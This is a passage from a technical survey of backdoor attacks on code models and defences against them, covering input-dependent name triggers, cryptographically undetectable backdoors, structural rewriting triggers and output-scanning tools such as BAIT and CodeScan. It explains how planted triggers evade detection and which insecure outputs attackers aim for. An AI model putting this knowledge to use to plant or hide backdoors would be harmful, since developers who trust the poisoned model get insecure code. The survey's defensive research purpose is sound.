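In these experiments, AFRAIDOOR also reduced the model's normal performance more than a fixed trigger did. It lowered F1 on clone detection by 2 to 4 percentage points compared with clean models, while CodePoisoner lowered it by less than one. This is probably because AFRAIDOOR trains the model to give wrong answers for names that occur in ordinary code. However, Yang and colleagues found almost no such loss on their own tasks.

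### STAB

AFRAIDOOR works less well when the attacker and the victim use different data. Chang and colleagues developed STAB (AAAI 2026) to address this. Like AFRAIDOOR, STAB gives each function its own names, but it chooses them all together, using a model trained so that small changes to its weights barely affect its performance. Names found on such a model are meant to exploit general patterns in code rather than peculiarities of one data set.

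Against victim models trained on Py150, a collection of Python files, STAB had an ASR of 77% to 80% and AFRAIDOOR had 63% to 69% when the attacker prepared them on other data. When the attacker also used Py150, the two were about equally effective.

Chang and colleagues tested STAB against spectral signatures, ONION and KillBadCode, but not against a trigger-inversion defence. KillBadCode found all or nearly all samples with fixed dead code but only 18% to 24% of STAB's samples. They mention EliBadCode but did not test it because it handles classification and search, whereas they tested STAB on summarization and name prediction.

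A defender indeed could not use EliBadCode unchanged, because a model that writes text has too many possible outputs to test one by one. But the researchers knew the target output and could have given it to the search, as Chen and colleagues did when they looked for natural triggers in summarization models. That experiment would show whether one string can weaken STAB even when the defender knows the target.

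It is unclear how well a single string could capture STAB's triggers. Chang and colleagues describe them as more diverse than AFRAIDOOR's, which would mean one string captures less. However, they infer this diversity from lower detection rates and don't measure how much the names vary between functions. STAB also transfers well because it is meant to exploit general patterns, and a single string might capture some of those.

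*AKRASIA* (2026), an attack on code models that reason before they answer, includes a trigger modelled on AFRAIDOOR, so input-dependent names are no longer limited to small fine-tuned models.

### Backdoors whose triggers nobody else can find

AFRAIDOOR and STAB make inversion harder but not impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that a stronger attack exists if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

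The attack uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The attacker adds the checking procedure to an ordinary classifier, using one part of each input as the message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure changes the classifier's output. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged.

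Only somebody with the secret key can create a valid signature. Without it, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even given all the weights. Gradient search fails too, because if it worked, it could be used to forge signatures. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an assumption modern cryptography also depends on.

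This defeats trigger inversion, but the construction does not disguise the checking procedure, so a defender who examines the weights might notice and remove it. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor, since the paper also shows how to build a network whose weights gradient descent leaves unchanged.

The same paper describes another construction that does hide the backdoor from people who have the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar construction relies on it being hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. In both, the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training.

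Here, however, the trigger is one fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who sees a triggered input can copy the change. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice version, outsiders who don't know the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the attacker's. A defender may therefore be able to find inputs that fool a model without being able to tell that it has a backdoor.

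*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines the two guarantees, so that outsiders can neither detect the backdoor from the weights nor copy its triggers. It also assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical, partly because even honest models must contain scrambled programs.

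Attacks on ordinary image models are closer to practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide small changes to a trained classifier's weights under random noise. Neural Cleanse and two later inversion methods did little better than chance at identifying which models had a backdoor. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Its trigger is a small change to the pixels, which has no direct equivalent in identifiers.

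### How far this is from attacks on code models

CodePoisoner, BadCode, AFRAIDOOR and STAB plant their backdoors through poisoned training data, whereas the signature attack writes its checking procedure directly into the model. Kaneko proves that a trigger rule can't have cryptographic protection if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned data.

The proof treats the backdoored model as a classifier for the trigger rule, because its backdoor activates on triggered inputs and not on others. If an attacker can train such a classifier from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can train one the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it through training either.

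Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers, $x$, and 16 secret weights, $w$. An input is a trigger if

$$\langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\;\ge\;512,$$

where $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum. When only one weight was non-zero, so that a single secret position mattered, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When all 16 weights were random, both stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had largely memorized their training examples without learning the rule.

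The result is less helpful to somebody who has just downloaded a code model, because it assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. This user has only clean code and would need trigger inversion to find the first examples, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

The proof also doesn't protect this user from the signature attack, since whoever publishes a finished model can change its weights however they like. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network most code models use. No published attack on a code model seems to do this. Valid signatures look random, so identifiers that contained one would probably look stranger than AFRAIDOOR's.

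*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* recommends more research on ways to neutralize backdoors without finding them. For triggers made of names, a defender could replace the programmer's names with random ones before the model reads the code. This would remove a ten-token name, the names AFRAIDOOR generates, or a signature spread over several variables, without the defender having to search for them. How much this hurts the model's performance depends on how much the task relies on names. Random names left CodeBERT's defect detection score unchanged in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, but a code search model would lose useful clues such as `filename`.

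## Triggers made of program structure

Replacing every name in a program removes triggers made of names, but not triggers made of program structure. Attackers create structural triggers by adding dead code, which has no effect on the program's behaviour, or by rewriting existing code into an equivalent but less common form.

### Dead code

A typical dead-code trigger is a block that can never run because its condition, such as `1 < 0`, is always false. An assertion that is always true or a variable that nothing uses would also work. Sun and colleagues left these triggers out of their work on EliBadCode because, they argue, people and static analysis tools (programs that inspect code without running it) can easily detect them.

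The user of a downloaded model can apply this idea by deleting unreachable blocks and unused variables from input code before passing it to the model. This works for simple cases, but no tool can recognize every condition that is always false. Other defences look for dead code in the input. *CodePurify* (2024) describes one of them, OSeqL, as suited to dead code in classification tasks but ineffective against renaming.

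Trigger inversion should in principle handle some dead-code triggers, because a fixed statement is a fixed string. The search would need a vocabulary that includes brackets and operators, and it would have to insert candidates between statements instead of replacing names with them. To avoid producing broken code, it could choose whole statements from a dictionary, as PELICAN does with whole machine instructions.

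*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai et al., 2026) includes a trigger that draws a new inert statement from a grammar for each function, so the poisoned samples share no constant string. If the model has learned to react to all such statements, any one of them activates the backdoor on every function. A defender could then detect the backdoor by finding a single statement, but unlearning that statement might leave the model sensitive to the others.

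### Rewriting code into a rarer form

The two loops below do the same thing.

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];

int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

Ye, Li and colleagues use different ways of writing equivalent code as triggers in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. They list 25 patterns of nine types, covering loops, increments, declarations and naming styles. The attacker rewrites all matching code in a poisoned function into one pattern and gives the function the target label.

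A structural trigger has to be fairly rare in clean code, or the model will see it too often with correct labels. Of the C samples the team examined, 21.24% contain a `for` loop and 14.88% contain a `while` loop, but only 1.71% contain `for (;;)` with the condition moved into the loop's body. With 1% of the defect detection data poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 43% for `while` and 77% for `for (;;)`.

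The table compares the rewriting attack on CodeBERT with a fixed dead-code trigger at two poisoning rates.

| Task | Rewriting, 1% | Rewriting, 5% | Dead code, 1% | Dead code, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 70.46% | 93.17% | 99.78% | 99.70% |
| Clone detection | 93.72% | 98.86% | 100% | 100% |
| Code translation | 78.31% | 96.24% | 90.63% | 99.42% |
| Code repair | 97.65% | 99.68% | 100% | 100% |

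Rewriting needs more poisoned data than dead code does on most tasks, but its ASR is above 90% on all four once 5% of the data is poisoned, which for Devign is about 1,090 functions. On the fifth task, code summarization in Java, Go, JavaScript and PHP, the ASR was 90% to 99% with 10% of the data poisoned. A version of StarCoder with three billion parameters was as vulnerable as the smaller models.

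Ye and colleagues count six programming languages, though their descriptions of the data conflict. They describe the clone detection and repair data as Java but list the triggers for them under C++ and Python.

Some of these triggers are not purely structural. The defect detection set includes names that start with an underscore, a trigger that reached an ASR of 97% at a poisoning rate of 1%, higher than any loop or declaration pattern. Uniform renaming would remove that trigger.

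### How well existing defences detect rewriting

Ye and colleagues tested four defences: activation clustering, spectral signatures, BadActs and DAN. All four look for individual samples with unusual internal representations, and none searches for a trigger.

According to the abstract, the average detection rate was over 25.13% lower for rewriting than for inserted triggers (dead code and altered names). In the results section, however, 25.13% is an upper limit on the average detection rate for rewriting on CodeBERT. The gap is larger for the other two models than the abstract reports. On CodeT5, the defences found an average of 18% of the samples poisoned by rewriting and 52% to 66% of those with inserted triggers. On StarCoder, they found 21% and 54% to 62%, respectively.

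Even these rates overstate how useful the defences are. Activation clustering did best on StarCoder, finding 48.4% of the rewritten samples, but it also flagged 26.5% of clean ones. In a set of 1,000 samples with 100 poisoned, it would catch 48 poisoned samples and discard 238 clean ones. On StarCoder, BadActs and DAN each flagged about 4.7% of clean samples but only 2.4% and 3.5% of poisoned ones, respectively, so a sample they flagged was less likely than average to be poisoned.

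People also did poorly at spotting rewritten code. Twenty participants with computer science backgrounds, working in two groups, had F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.48 for rewritten code, compared with 0.84 and 0.92 for dead code. The argument for leaving out statement triggers because they are easy to notice therefore doesn't apply to rewritten code.

### Why a search over names cannot express a loop form

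Suppose the trigger is the change from `for` to `while` in the example above. EliBadCode's vocabulary filter keeps the word `while` because it consists of letters, but removes the brackets, braces and semicolons that make it a loop.

Candidate triggers are also limited to replacing identifiers. The search could turn `i` or `s` into `while`, but it couldn't remove `for`, move `i++` to the end of the body or add braces. If the backdoor activates when a function has `while` loops and no `for` loops, part of the trigger is the absence of `for` loops, which no inserted string can create.

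Even if both restrictions were lifted, gradients would still be hard to use. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) swaps one token at a time, but rewriting a loop changes many positions at once, and the changes depend on the function. Replacing `for` alone gives `while (int i = 0; i < n; i++)`, which doesn't compile. Gradually mixing the original and rewritten loops, as DBS mixes tokens, doesn't work well either, because the loops have different numbers of tokens, so their positions don't match.

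The trigger is really a rule $T$ that turns one program into another. The inversion loss would have to be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\;\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(T(x)),\,y\big),$$

with the search running over rules instead of strings. Names that change with the input raise a similar difficulty, but there the defender at least knows that the rule chooses names.

Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about natural triggers. They argue, but do not show experimentally, that current gradient-based inversion works only for triggers made of tokens, because structure has to satisfy parsers, compilers and type checkers and can't easily be represented as a differentiable variable. No published study seems to have tested an inversion defence on a code model backdoored by rewriting.

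### Could a string stand in for the structure?

As with AFRAIDOOR, a search over names might still return something useful, but only if some string activates the same internal feature as the rewritten code.

Suppose the last layer gives a large weight to a feature that detects `while` loops. The token `while`, placed where a name should be, might partly activate that feature. Unlearning this token would then reduce the weight, so a real `while` loop would also lose much of its effect as a trigger. If the search instead returned an ordinary adversarial perturbation, unlearning it would leave the backdoor intact.

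A rare form such as `for (;;)` is less likely to have a good stand-in, because its tokens are all common and only their arrangement is unusual.

A simple experiment could settle this, since both teams have released their code. Researchers could poison a defect detector with one loop form, run EliBadCode, and measure the ASR of that form after unlearning. They would also need a control fine-tuned on clean code alone, because clean functions already contain some `while` loops with correct labels.

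Finding part of a structural trigger may sometimes be enough to remove most of a backdoor. Ye and colleagues trained a model on functions that combined `for (;;)` with the increment `++i`. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 80% with both patterns, 81% with the loop alone and 21% with the increment alone. The model relied mainly on the loop, much as the model with the `testo_init` backdoor relied on `testo`, so unlearning the loop form would probably remove most of this backdoor.

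### Trying known rewrites one by one

The 25 patterns are few enough that a defender who suspects a structural trigger may not need gradients. The defender can test each pattern directly by rewriting some clean functions into it and counting how many predictions change to each label.

There are at most 300 pairs of patterns, so testing each pattern and each pair on 30 functions would take up to 9,750 predictions per label, far fewer than EliBadCode's search needs. If one rewrite flips nearly every function to the same label, the defender can apply it to clean functions, keep their correct labels, and train the model on them to unlearn the rule.

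The count should include only predictions that change, because otherwise a defender could mistake ordinary errors for a backdoor. Lee and colleagues report ASRs of 70.7% and 73.9% for two kinds of dead code on defect detection, 14.0 and 18.1 points higher than for an unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned model must therefore have given the attacker's label about 56% of the time, probably because it was already wrong about many of the functions.

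The weakness of this approach is that it tests only a fixed list of patterns. Ye and colleagues name forms that their 25 patterns don't cover, such as Python's rarely used `for`-`else` and recursion in place of a simple loop. An attacker could use one of these as a trigger, and the defender's test would miss it. The rewriting tool also has to preserve the program's behaviour, because otherwise a changed prediction may be correct rather than a sign of a trigger.

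The defender could skip detection and fine-tune the model on many random rewrites with correct labels. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar method, invariance training, but did not test it. Like detection, fine-tuning would miss forms that are not on the list.

### Rewriting all code to a standard form

A simpler remedy is normalization, which converts all code to one standard form before the model processes it. For identifier triggers, it renames every identifier in a uniform way, such as `var1` or `func1`. Ye and colleagues treat uniform renaming as a solution to these triggers but don't measure how much the model's performance drops without meaningful names.

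For structural triggers, the standard form must also specify the code style. The table shows what happened when the team imposed different loop forms on a defect detector's data. The trigger was `for (;;)`, and the poisoning rate was 5%.

| Form imposed | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.09% | 62.06% |
| `for` loop without a condition in its header | 7.15% | 63.45% |
| `while` loop | 88.95% | 62.01% |
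| `for (;;)`, the trigger itself | 99.23% | 61.75% |

Normalization almost eliminated the attack, without reducing accuracy, when it replaced the trigger with another form of `for` loop. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops hardly changed the attack success rate, which is surprising because converting every `for` loop should also remove `for (;;)`. The tool may have converted only loops in the usual format. A thorough normalizer would convert every kind of loop to the same form.

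The last row is also hard to explain. Ye and colleagues write that the conversion applies to all samples before training. Clean functions with loops would then also contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, which should weaken the trigger's link to the target label. In the team's test with naming styles, the average ASR fell below 50% once 60% of the clean data contained the trigger's pattern.

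The exact figures deserve some caution because different tables in the paper give ASRs from 59% to 86% for `for (;;)` at a poisoning rate of 1%.

The user of a downloaded model can normalize only its inputs, because the model is already trained. If the standard form they chose were also the attacker's trigger, normalizing would activate the backdoor on every function with a loop. Testing the known rewrites first would reveal this. A model trained on ordinary code might also be less accurate on normalized code, so the user would have to measure its accuracy again or fine-tune it on code in the standard form.

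No standard form can cover every equivalent way of writing a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. Large language models (LLMs) might cover more cases than fixed rules. Ye and colleagues asked ten of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to rewrite 100 poisoned samples from each attack in a standard style. On average, the models disrupted 63.45% of the structural triggers and 97.03% of the inserted ones.

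If the backdoor flips 93% of functions whose trigger survives, as in defect detection at a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR after rewriting would still be about 34%. The best model, Llama 3 70B, disrupted 76.67% of the structural triggers. The worst, Qwen2.5 14B, disrupted 48.17%, though the paper's discussion wrongly calls it the most effective defence. All ten models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones given precise instructions about loops and declarations might do better.

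The experiment measures how many triggers are disrupted, but a defender also needs the rewritten code to behave like the original. This matters especially in defect detection, because an LLM rewriting a function may fix the flaw the detector is supposed to find. The detector would then correctly classify the new version as safe while the original remained defective. Rewriting every input also adds cost and delay, and Ye and colleagues consider it impractical for training sets with millions of samples.

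### Searching program graphs

Chen and colleagues propose looking for structural triggers in graphs instead of token sequences. The tool Joern can convert source code into a code property graph, which combines the program's syntax, the order in which its statements can run, and the flow of data between them. The researchers would then use a graph neural network, or a method for explaining one, to find connected parts of the graph that are unusually strongly associated with one label.

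The graph representation suits these triggers because a loop form scattered over many tokens becomes a small group of connected nodes, which looks much the same in every function whatever the variables are called.

A defender with only clean code has no samples that pair a planted trigger with the attacker's label, so they can't learn the association from that data. They would have to rewrite functions, run them through the suspect model, and look for structures shared by the functions whose predictions flip. This can find only structures that occur in the rewritten code. Natural triggers are easier in this respect because they come from the clean data itself.

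The suspect model also takes tokens as input, so a search that edits the graph has to turn each result back into source code. Deleting an arbitrary node may leave a graph that corresponds to no program. The search would therefore need edits that always produce an equivalent program, such as replacing a whole loop. It could test these edits one at a time and keep the best, as GCG does with tokens, but it would have no gradient for choosing which edits to test. Chen and colleagues propose this search as future work.

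### UNICORN: searching in a transformed space

Image researchers faced a similar problem with triggers that affect a whole picture, such as colour filters or slight warping. Neural Cleanse searches for a fixed patch of pixels, but a filter changes the pixels of each picture differently. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) also searches for a different representation of the image, in which the trigger may become a fixed pattern.

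If $\phi$ converts an image to the new representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the triggered image is

$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big),$$

where $m$ is a mask, $t$ is a pattern and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from Neural Cleanse. UNICORN uses two neural networks for $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ and trains them together with the mask and pattern. It requires the networks to reproduce an unaltered image closely, the mask to be small, and the triggered image to look similar to the original.

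These conditions alone would allow many transformations that fool the model without using the backdoor, so UNICORN adds a test on the model's internal representations. It takes a small part (10% by default) of the representation of a triggered image and combines it with the rest of the representation of a different image. The combination must still produce the target label, on the reasoning that a backdoor overrides whatever else the model has detected.

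On nine image models and eight kinds of attack, UNICORN's inverted triggers had an average ASR of 95.60%.

The same idea would make a loop form easy to express. If $\phi$ describes a program by what it does plus a list of style choices, such as "loops: `for`" and "increments: `i++`", then changing the loop entry to `while` is the same small edit for every function, with a mask that selects that one entry. The table shows what would have to replace each part of UNICORN.

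| Part of UNICORN | Why it works for images | What code would need |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks that convert and restore the input | Small errors are harmless | Exact conversion, since one wrong token can break a program |
| Small mask | Limits how much of the representation changes | A limit on the number of style choices changed |
| Visual similarity | Keeps the picture recognizable | Proof or tests that the program behaves as before |
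| Test on internal representations | Uses vectors inside the model | Probably little change, since code models also use vectors |

A parser and a program that turns the parsed form back into code could provide the exact conversion, but gradients can't pass through them. If the list of style choices is short, the defender can try them all. This repeats the test of known rewrites, with UNICORN's internal check added to help reject false alarms. A neural network that learned its own description of style might find forms missing from the list, but it would have to produce working programs that behave as before. No published version of UNICORN for code seems to exist.

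## Code generation: recovering the insecure output instead of the trigger

A model that writes code has no short list of labels to search one by one, since the attacker's output can be any text. Even for an output of seven tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are

$$32{,}000^7\approx 3.4\times 10^{31}$$

possibilities, and insecure code is often longer. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in summarization and repair by choosing the outputs themselves, which a defender can't do. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), which adapts trigger inversion to large language models, still assumes that the defender has clean prompts for every response the attacker might have picked.

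### Optimizing trigger and output together

The obvious alternative is to search for both at once. EliBadCode does this in code search, where the unknown output is a single target word. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), tried it on language models that generate text. (Shen had also led the work on DBS.)

Their version builds the output one token at a time. It first looks for a trigger that makes the model start its answer with the same token whatever the prompt, and takes that token as the beginning of the attacker's output. It then adjusts the trigger until the second token agrees across prompts too, and so on. Let $P_i^{(k)}$ be the model's probabilities for the $k$-th output token when prompt $i$ contains the trigger, and let $\hat a_k$ be the tokens already chosen. At step $t$, the search minimizes

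$$\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i^{(t)}\,\big\|\,P_j^{(t)}\big)\;-\;\sum_i\sum_{k<t}\log P_i^{(k)}(\hat a_k).$$

The KL divergence in the first term measures how much the model's next-token distributions differ between two prompts. The second term keeps the trigger effective on the earlier tokens.

Shen and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and an output defending animal cruelty. They ran four search methods, including GCG and DBS, for 1,000 iterations each. The loss rose and fell sharply, especially when the search moved to a new token, and ended near 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output.

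They argue that each new output token adds a requirement the trigger must meet. A change to the trigger that helps with the fifth token can disrupt the first four, so the gradients stop giving a useful direction. An early mistake also carries forward, because the search builds the rest of the output on the first token it chose.

Across 122 models, five methods adapted in this way had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results were worse on code, where GCG, PEZ and DBS didn't recover the insecure output from any of 20 poisoned models.

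### Poisoning without a trigger

Some poisoned code models have no trigger to find. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks with and without a trigger, using Flask, a Python framework for websites. The safe way to produce a page is to call `render_template()`. The attacker wants the model to suggest `jinja2.Template().render()` instead, which bypasses Flask's protections and can let one visitor run scripts in another visitor's browser.

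In the backdoor version, the training data contains pairs of samples, one with the safe call in ordinary code and the other with the unsafe call in the same code plus a trigger, such as a particular comment. The model learns to write the unsafe call only after the trigger.

In the version without a trigger, the attacker supplies only the unsafe samples, and the model learns to write the unsafe call in any function that is about to produce a page. The surrounding code acts as the trigger, and Flask developers write that code without any help from the attacker.

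The two versions share the attacker's insecure output, so searching for that output instead of the trigger can in principle detect both. This approach is called target inversion.

### BAIT: starting the attacker's sentence

BAIT relies on a side effect of training language models to predict each token from all the tokens before it. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it.

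Suppose that 1% of the training samples are poisoned and that the attacker's sentence starts with a word that opens only one clean answer in 10,000. Of all the answers that start with this word, the poisoned share is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.0001}\approx 99\%.$$

After this first word, a model can continue with the attacker's sentence and rarely be wrong. It could also check the prompt for the trigger, but training did little to encourage this because the sentence never appeared without one. If the word instead opens 1% of clean answers, only about 50% of the answers that start with it are poisoned, and the second word is harder to predict. But hardly any clean answers share the first two or three words of the attacker's sentence.

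Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on these probabilities, assuming that the trigger and the output occur only in poisoned data. BAIT turns the idea into a search:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and append one vocabulary token to each, as if the model had already begun its answer with that token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, add it to the answer. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token. In between, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one that makes the following step most certain.
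4. Continue for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends its answer, then compute a score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary. If the best score is above 0.9, report a backdoor.

The score, called the Q-score, is the average probability of the tokens in the recovered answer:

$$Q(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[P\big(\hat a_t\mid x,\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1}\big)\Big],$$

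where $x$ ranges over the clean prompts and $m$ is the length of the answer. The sum starts at 2 because the defender supplies the first token. (The formula in the paper includes the first token, but the algorithm skips it.)

For example, with two prompts and a four-token answer, the model might give the second token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, the third 1.00 and 0.96, and the fourth 0.99 and 0.97. The averages are 0.90, 0.98 and 0.98, and the Q-score is 0.95. With an ordinary starting token, the averages might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, for a Q-score of 0.3.

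Step 3 has to look ahead because an average over 20 prompts is only rough. In one model, the attacker's output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, so the scan missed the backdoor. BAIT tried both words. The most likely word after "are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, and looking ahead would have been unnecessary.

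BAIT has to try only 32,000 starting tokens instead of 10³¹ whole outputs, and it needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. On the same 122 models, it averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 and 13 minutes per scan. It recovered the planted command `rm -rf /newsdata.db` from a version of GPT-3.5 that the team had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT won both of the competition's rounds on large language models.

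The method works only if the attacker wants roughly the same output every time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't apply to a backdoor that removes a model's safety training, because the harmful answer then varies with the question.

An attacker can also weaken the links between the output's words by scattering some of those words through clean answers during training. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data and altered another 20% this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the attack still worked 91% of the time. But the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, and it produced the attacker's output for 9% of prompts without the trigger.

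### Why ordinary code misleads BAIT

BAIT looks for output that repeats across prompts, but harmless code repeats too. If a line starts with `month`, a code model is likely to continue with `= ['January', 'February', 'March'` whatever came before. This continuation gets a high Q-score because there is only one usual way to list the months. Yan and colleagues found that BAIT flagged 19 of 27 clean code models.

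The opposite error arises because the same flaw can take many forms. After the token `with`, a poisoned Flask model might write either of these:

```python
with open("index.html") as f:
    return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render()

with open("order.html") as page:
    return jinja2.Template(page.read()).render()
```

The flaw is the same, but the file name depends on the prompt. If ten file names are equally likely, the entropy of the next token (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) is at least 2.3. By default, BAIT abandons a starting token when the entropy reaches 1, so the scan would stop before it reached the dangerous line.

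Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token to separate these problems from the difficulty of finding that token. BAIT still recovered the insecure output from only 36 of 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters (42.9%). It stopped early on 24 models and returned the wrong code on the other 24.

The Q-score didn't reliably separate correct results from incorrect ones either. When a model added harmless lines after the insecure code, those lines varied, which lowered the score of a correct result. In other cases, BAIT recovered the first line of the attack correctly, but the model turned the remaining lines into comments. The highest scores for correct results came almost entirely from one attack with unusually long output, which the models had probably memorized more thoroughly.

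### CodeScan: comparing structure instead of tokens

Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to handle both kinds of error. Like BAIT, it tries every starting token, but it compares the structure of the resulting code and then checks whether that code is insecure.

The defender first names a type of vulnerability, such as unsafe page rendering, and supplies 20 clean prompts for it. Each prompt is a piece of real code that stops just before the security-sensitive call. For each starting token, CodeScan has the model continue all 20 prompts for up to 60 tokens.

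It then converts each line of the results into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a statement fit together. In each tree, it replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders. In the Flask example, both first lines become roughly `with open(ARG) as VAR`, so they match despite their different file names.

CodeScan groups the 20 results by the structure of their first line. If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan keeps that group and moves on to the second line. Groups of 13, 4 and 3 would pass this test. If no group dominates, CodeScan measures how evenly the results are spread. With groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 73% of its maximum, below the limit of 85%, so CodeScan follows the two largest groups. With four groups of five, the entropy is at its maximum, so CodeScan stops and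 keeps the lines that agreed up to that point.

The placeholders hide details that may determine whether code is safe. For example, one attack turns off website certificate checks by adding one argument, `verify=flag_enc`, to an ordinary download command. CodeScan therefore goes back to the original results in the group and restores each argument by majority vote.

Finally, it uses a large language model (GPT-5 mini in the main experiments) to check whether the reconstructed code contains the named vulnerability. If so, it reports the code model as poisoned. Otherwise, it continues with the next starting token. The `month` example reaches this step, where the language model should classify a list of months as harmless.

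### Results on 117 models

The tests covered 90 poisoned and 27 clean models from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. All but six had 7 billion parameters. The attacks, some with triggers and some without, made models generate code with unsafe page rendering, disabled certificate checks, or network connections open to every interface.

The table covers the 7B models. "LLM check" means asking GPT-5 mini whether the code is insecure. Every method had a limit of six hours per scan.

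| Method | F1, page rendering | F1, certificates | F1, network | Clean models flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT + LLM check | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| LLM check alone | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |

CodeScan's average F1 is about 0.98. It also detected all six larger models, including a CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters.

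Yan and colleagues report an accuracy above 97%, but the figure depends on whether a detection counts as correct when the recovered code is wrong. CodeScan flagged all 90 poisoned models and cleared 25 of the 27 clean ones, an accuracy of 98%. In three of the poisoned models, it recovered the wrong code. Counting those as errors lowers the accuracy to 96%.

Two of the three errors involve TrojanPuzzle, an attack whose output reuses a word from the trigger. Since the clean prompts didn't contain the word `render`, the models omitted it and wrote `jinja2.Template(f.read()).()`, which isn't valid Python.

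The strong result for the LLM check alone suggests that most of CodeScan's accuracy comes from the language model that judges the code. Comparing structures mainly saves time and money, because it leaves much less code to judge. In the certificate scans that all the methods completed successfully, CodeScan made 201 calls to GPT-5 mini, costing $0.02, while the LLM check alone made 602 calls, costing $2.68. The accuracy of the LLM check alone is also somewhat inflated, because if it found nothing within six hours, the team let it examine the output for the correct first token. A real defender wouldn't know that token, and CodeScan wasn't given it.

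Yan and colleagues describe CodeScan as 5.5 times faster than the most effective alternative. That ratio matches its speed advantage over BAIT with an LLM check. CodeScan is three times faster than the LLM check alone, which is far more accurate than BAIT with the check. CodeScan's average running time ranged from 18 seconds for one group of StarCoder2 models to four hours for one group of CodeLlama models, partly because a scan ends as soon as it finds insecure code.

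### What CodeScan can miss

The defender has to know which type of flaw to look for. A scan for unsafe page rendering uses prompts about web pages, so it wouldn't reveal that the same model writes weak encryption. Yan and colleagues argue that auditors normally concentrate on a few serious and well-understood flaws, and that attackers tend to choose such flaws too. They tested two further types, unsafe file access and unsafe loading of stored data, and CodeScan detected all six poisoned models. But an attacker who knows which types a company checks can choose a different one.

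*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeSIFT, which doesn't require the user to name a type of flaw. It measures how generated code would affect the model's parameters and tests whether a set of prompts differs from a harmless reference set. But detecting prompts that elicit insecure code is a different problem from scanning the model for hidden behaviour.

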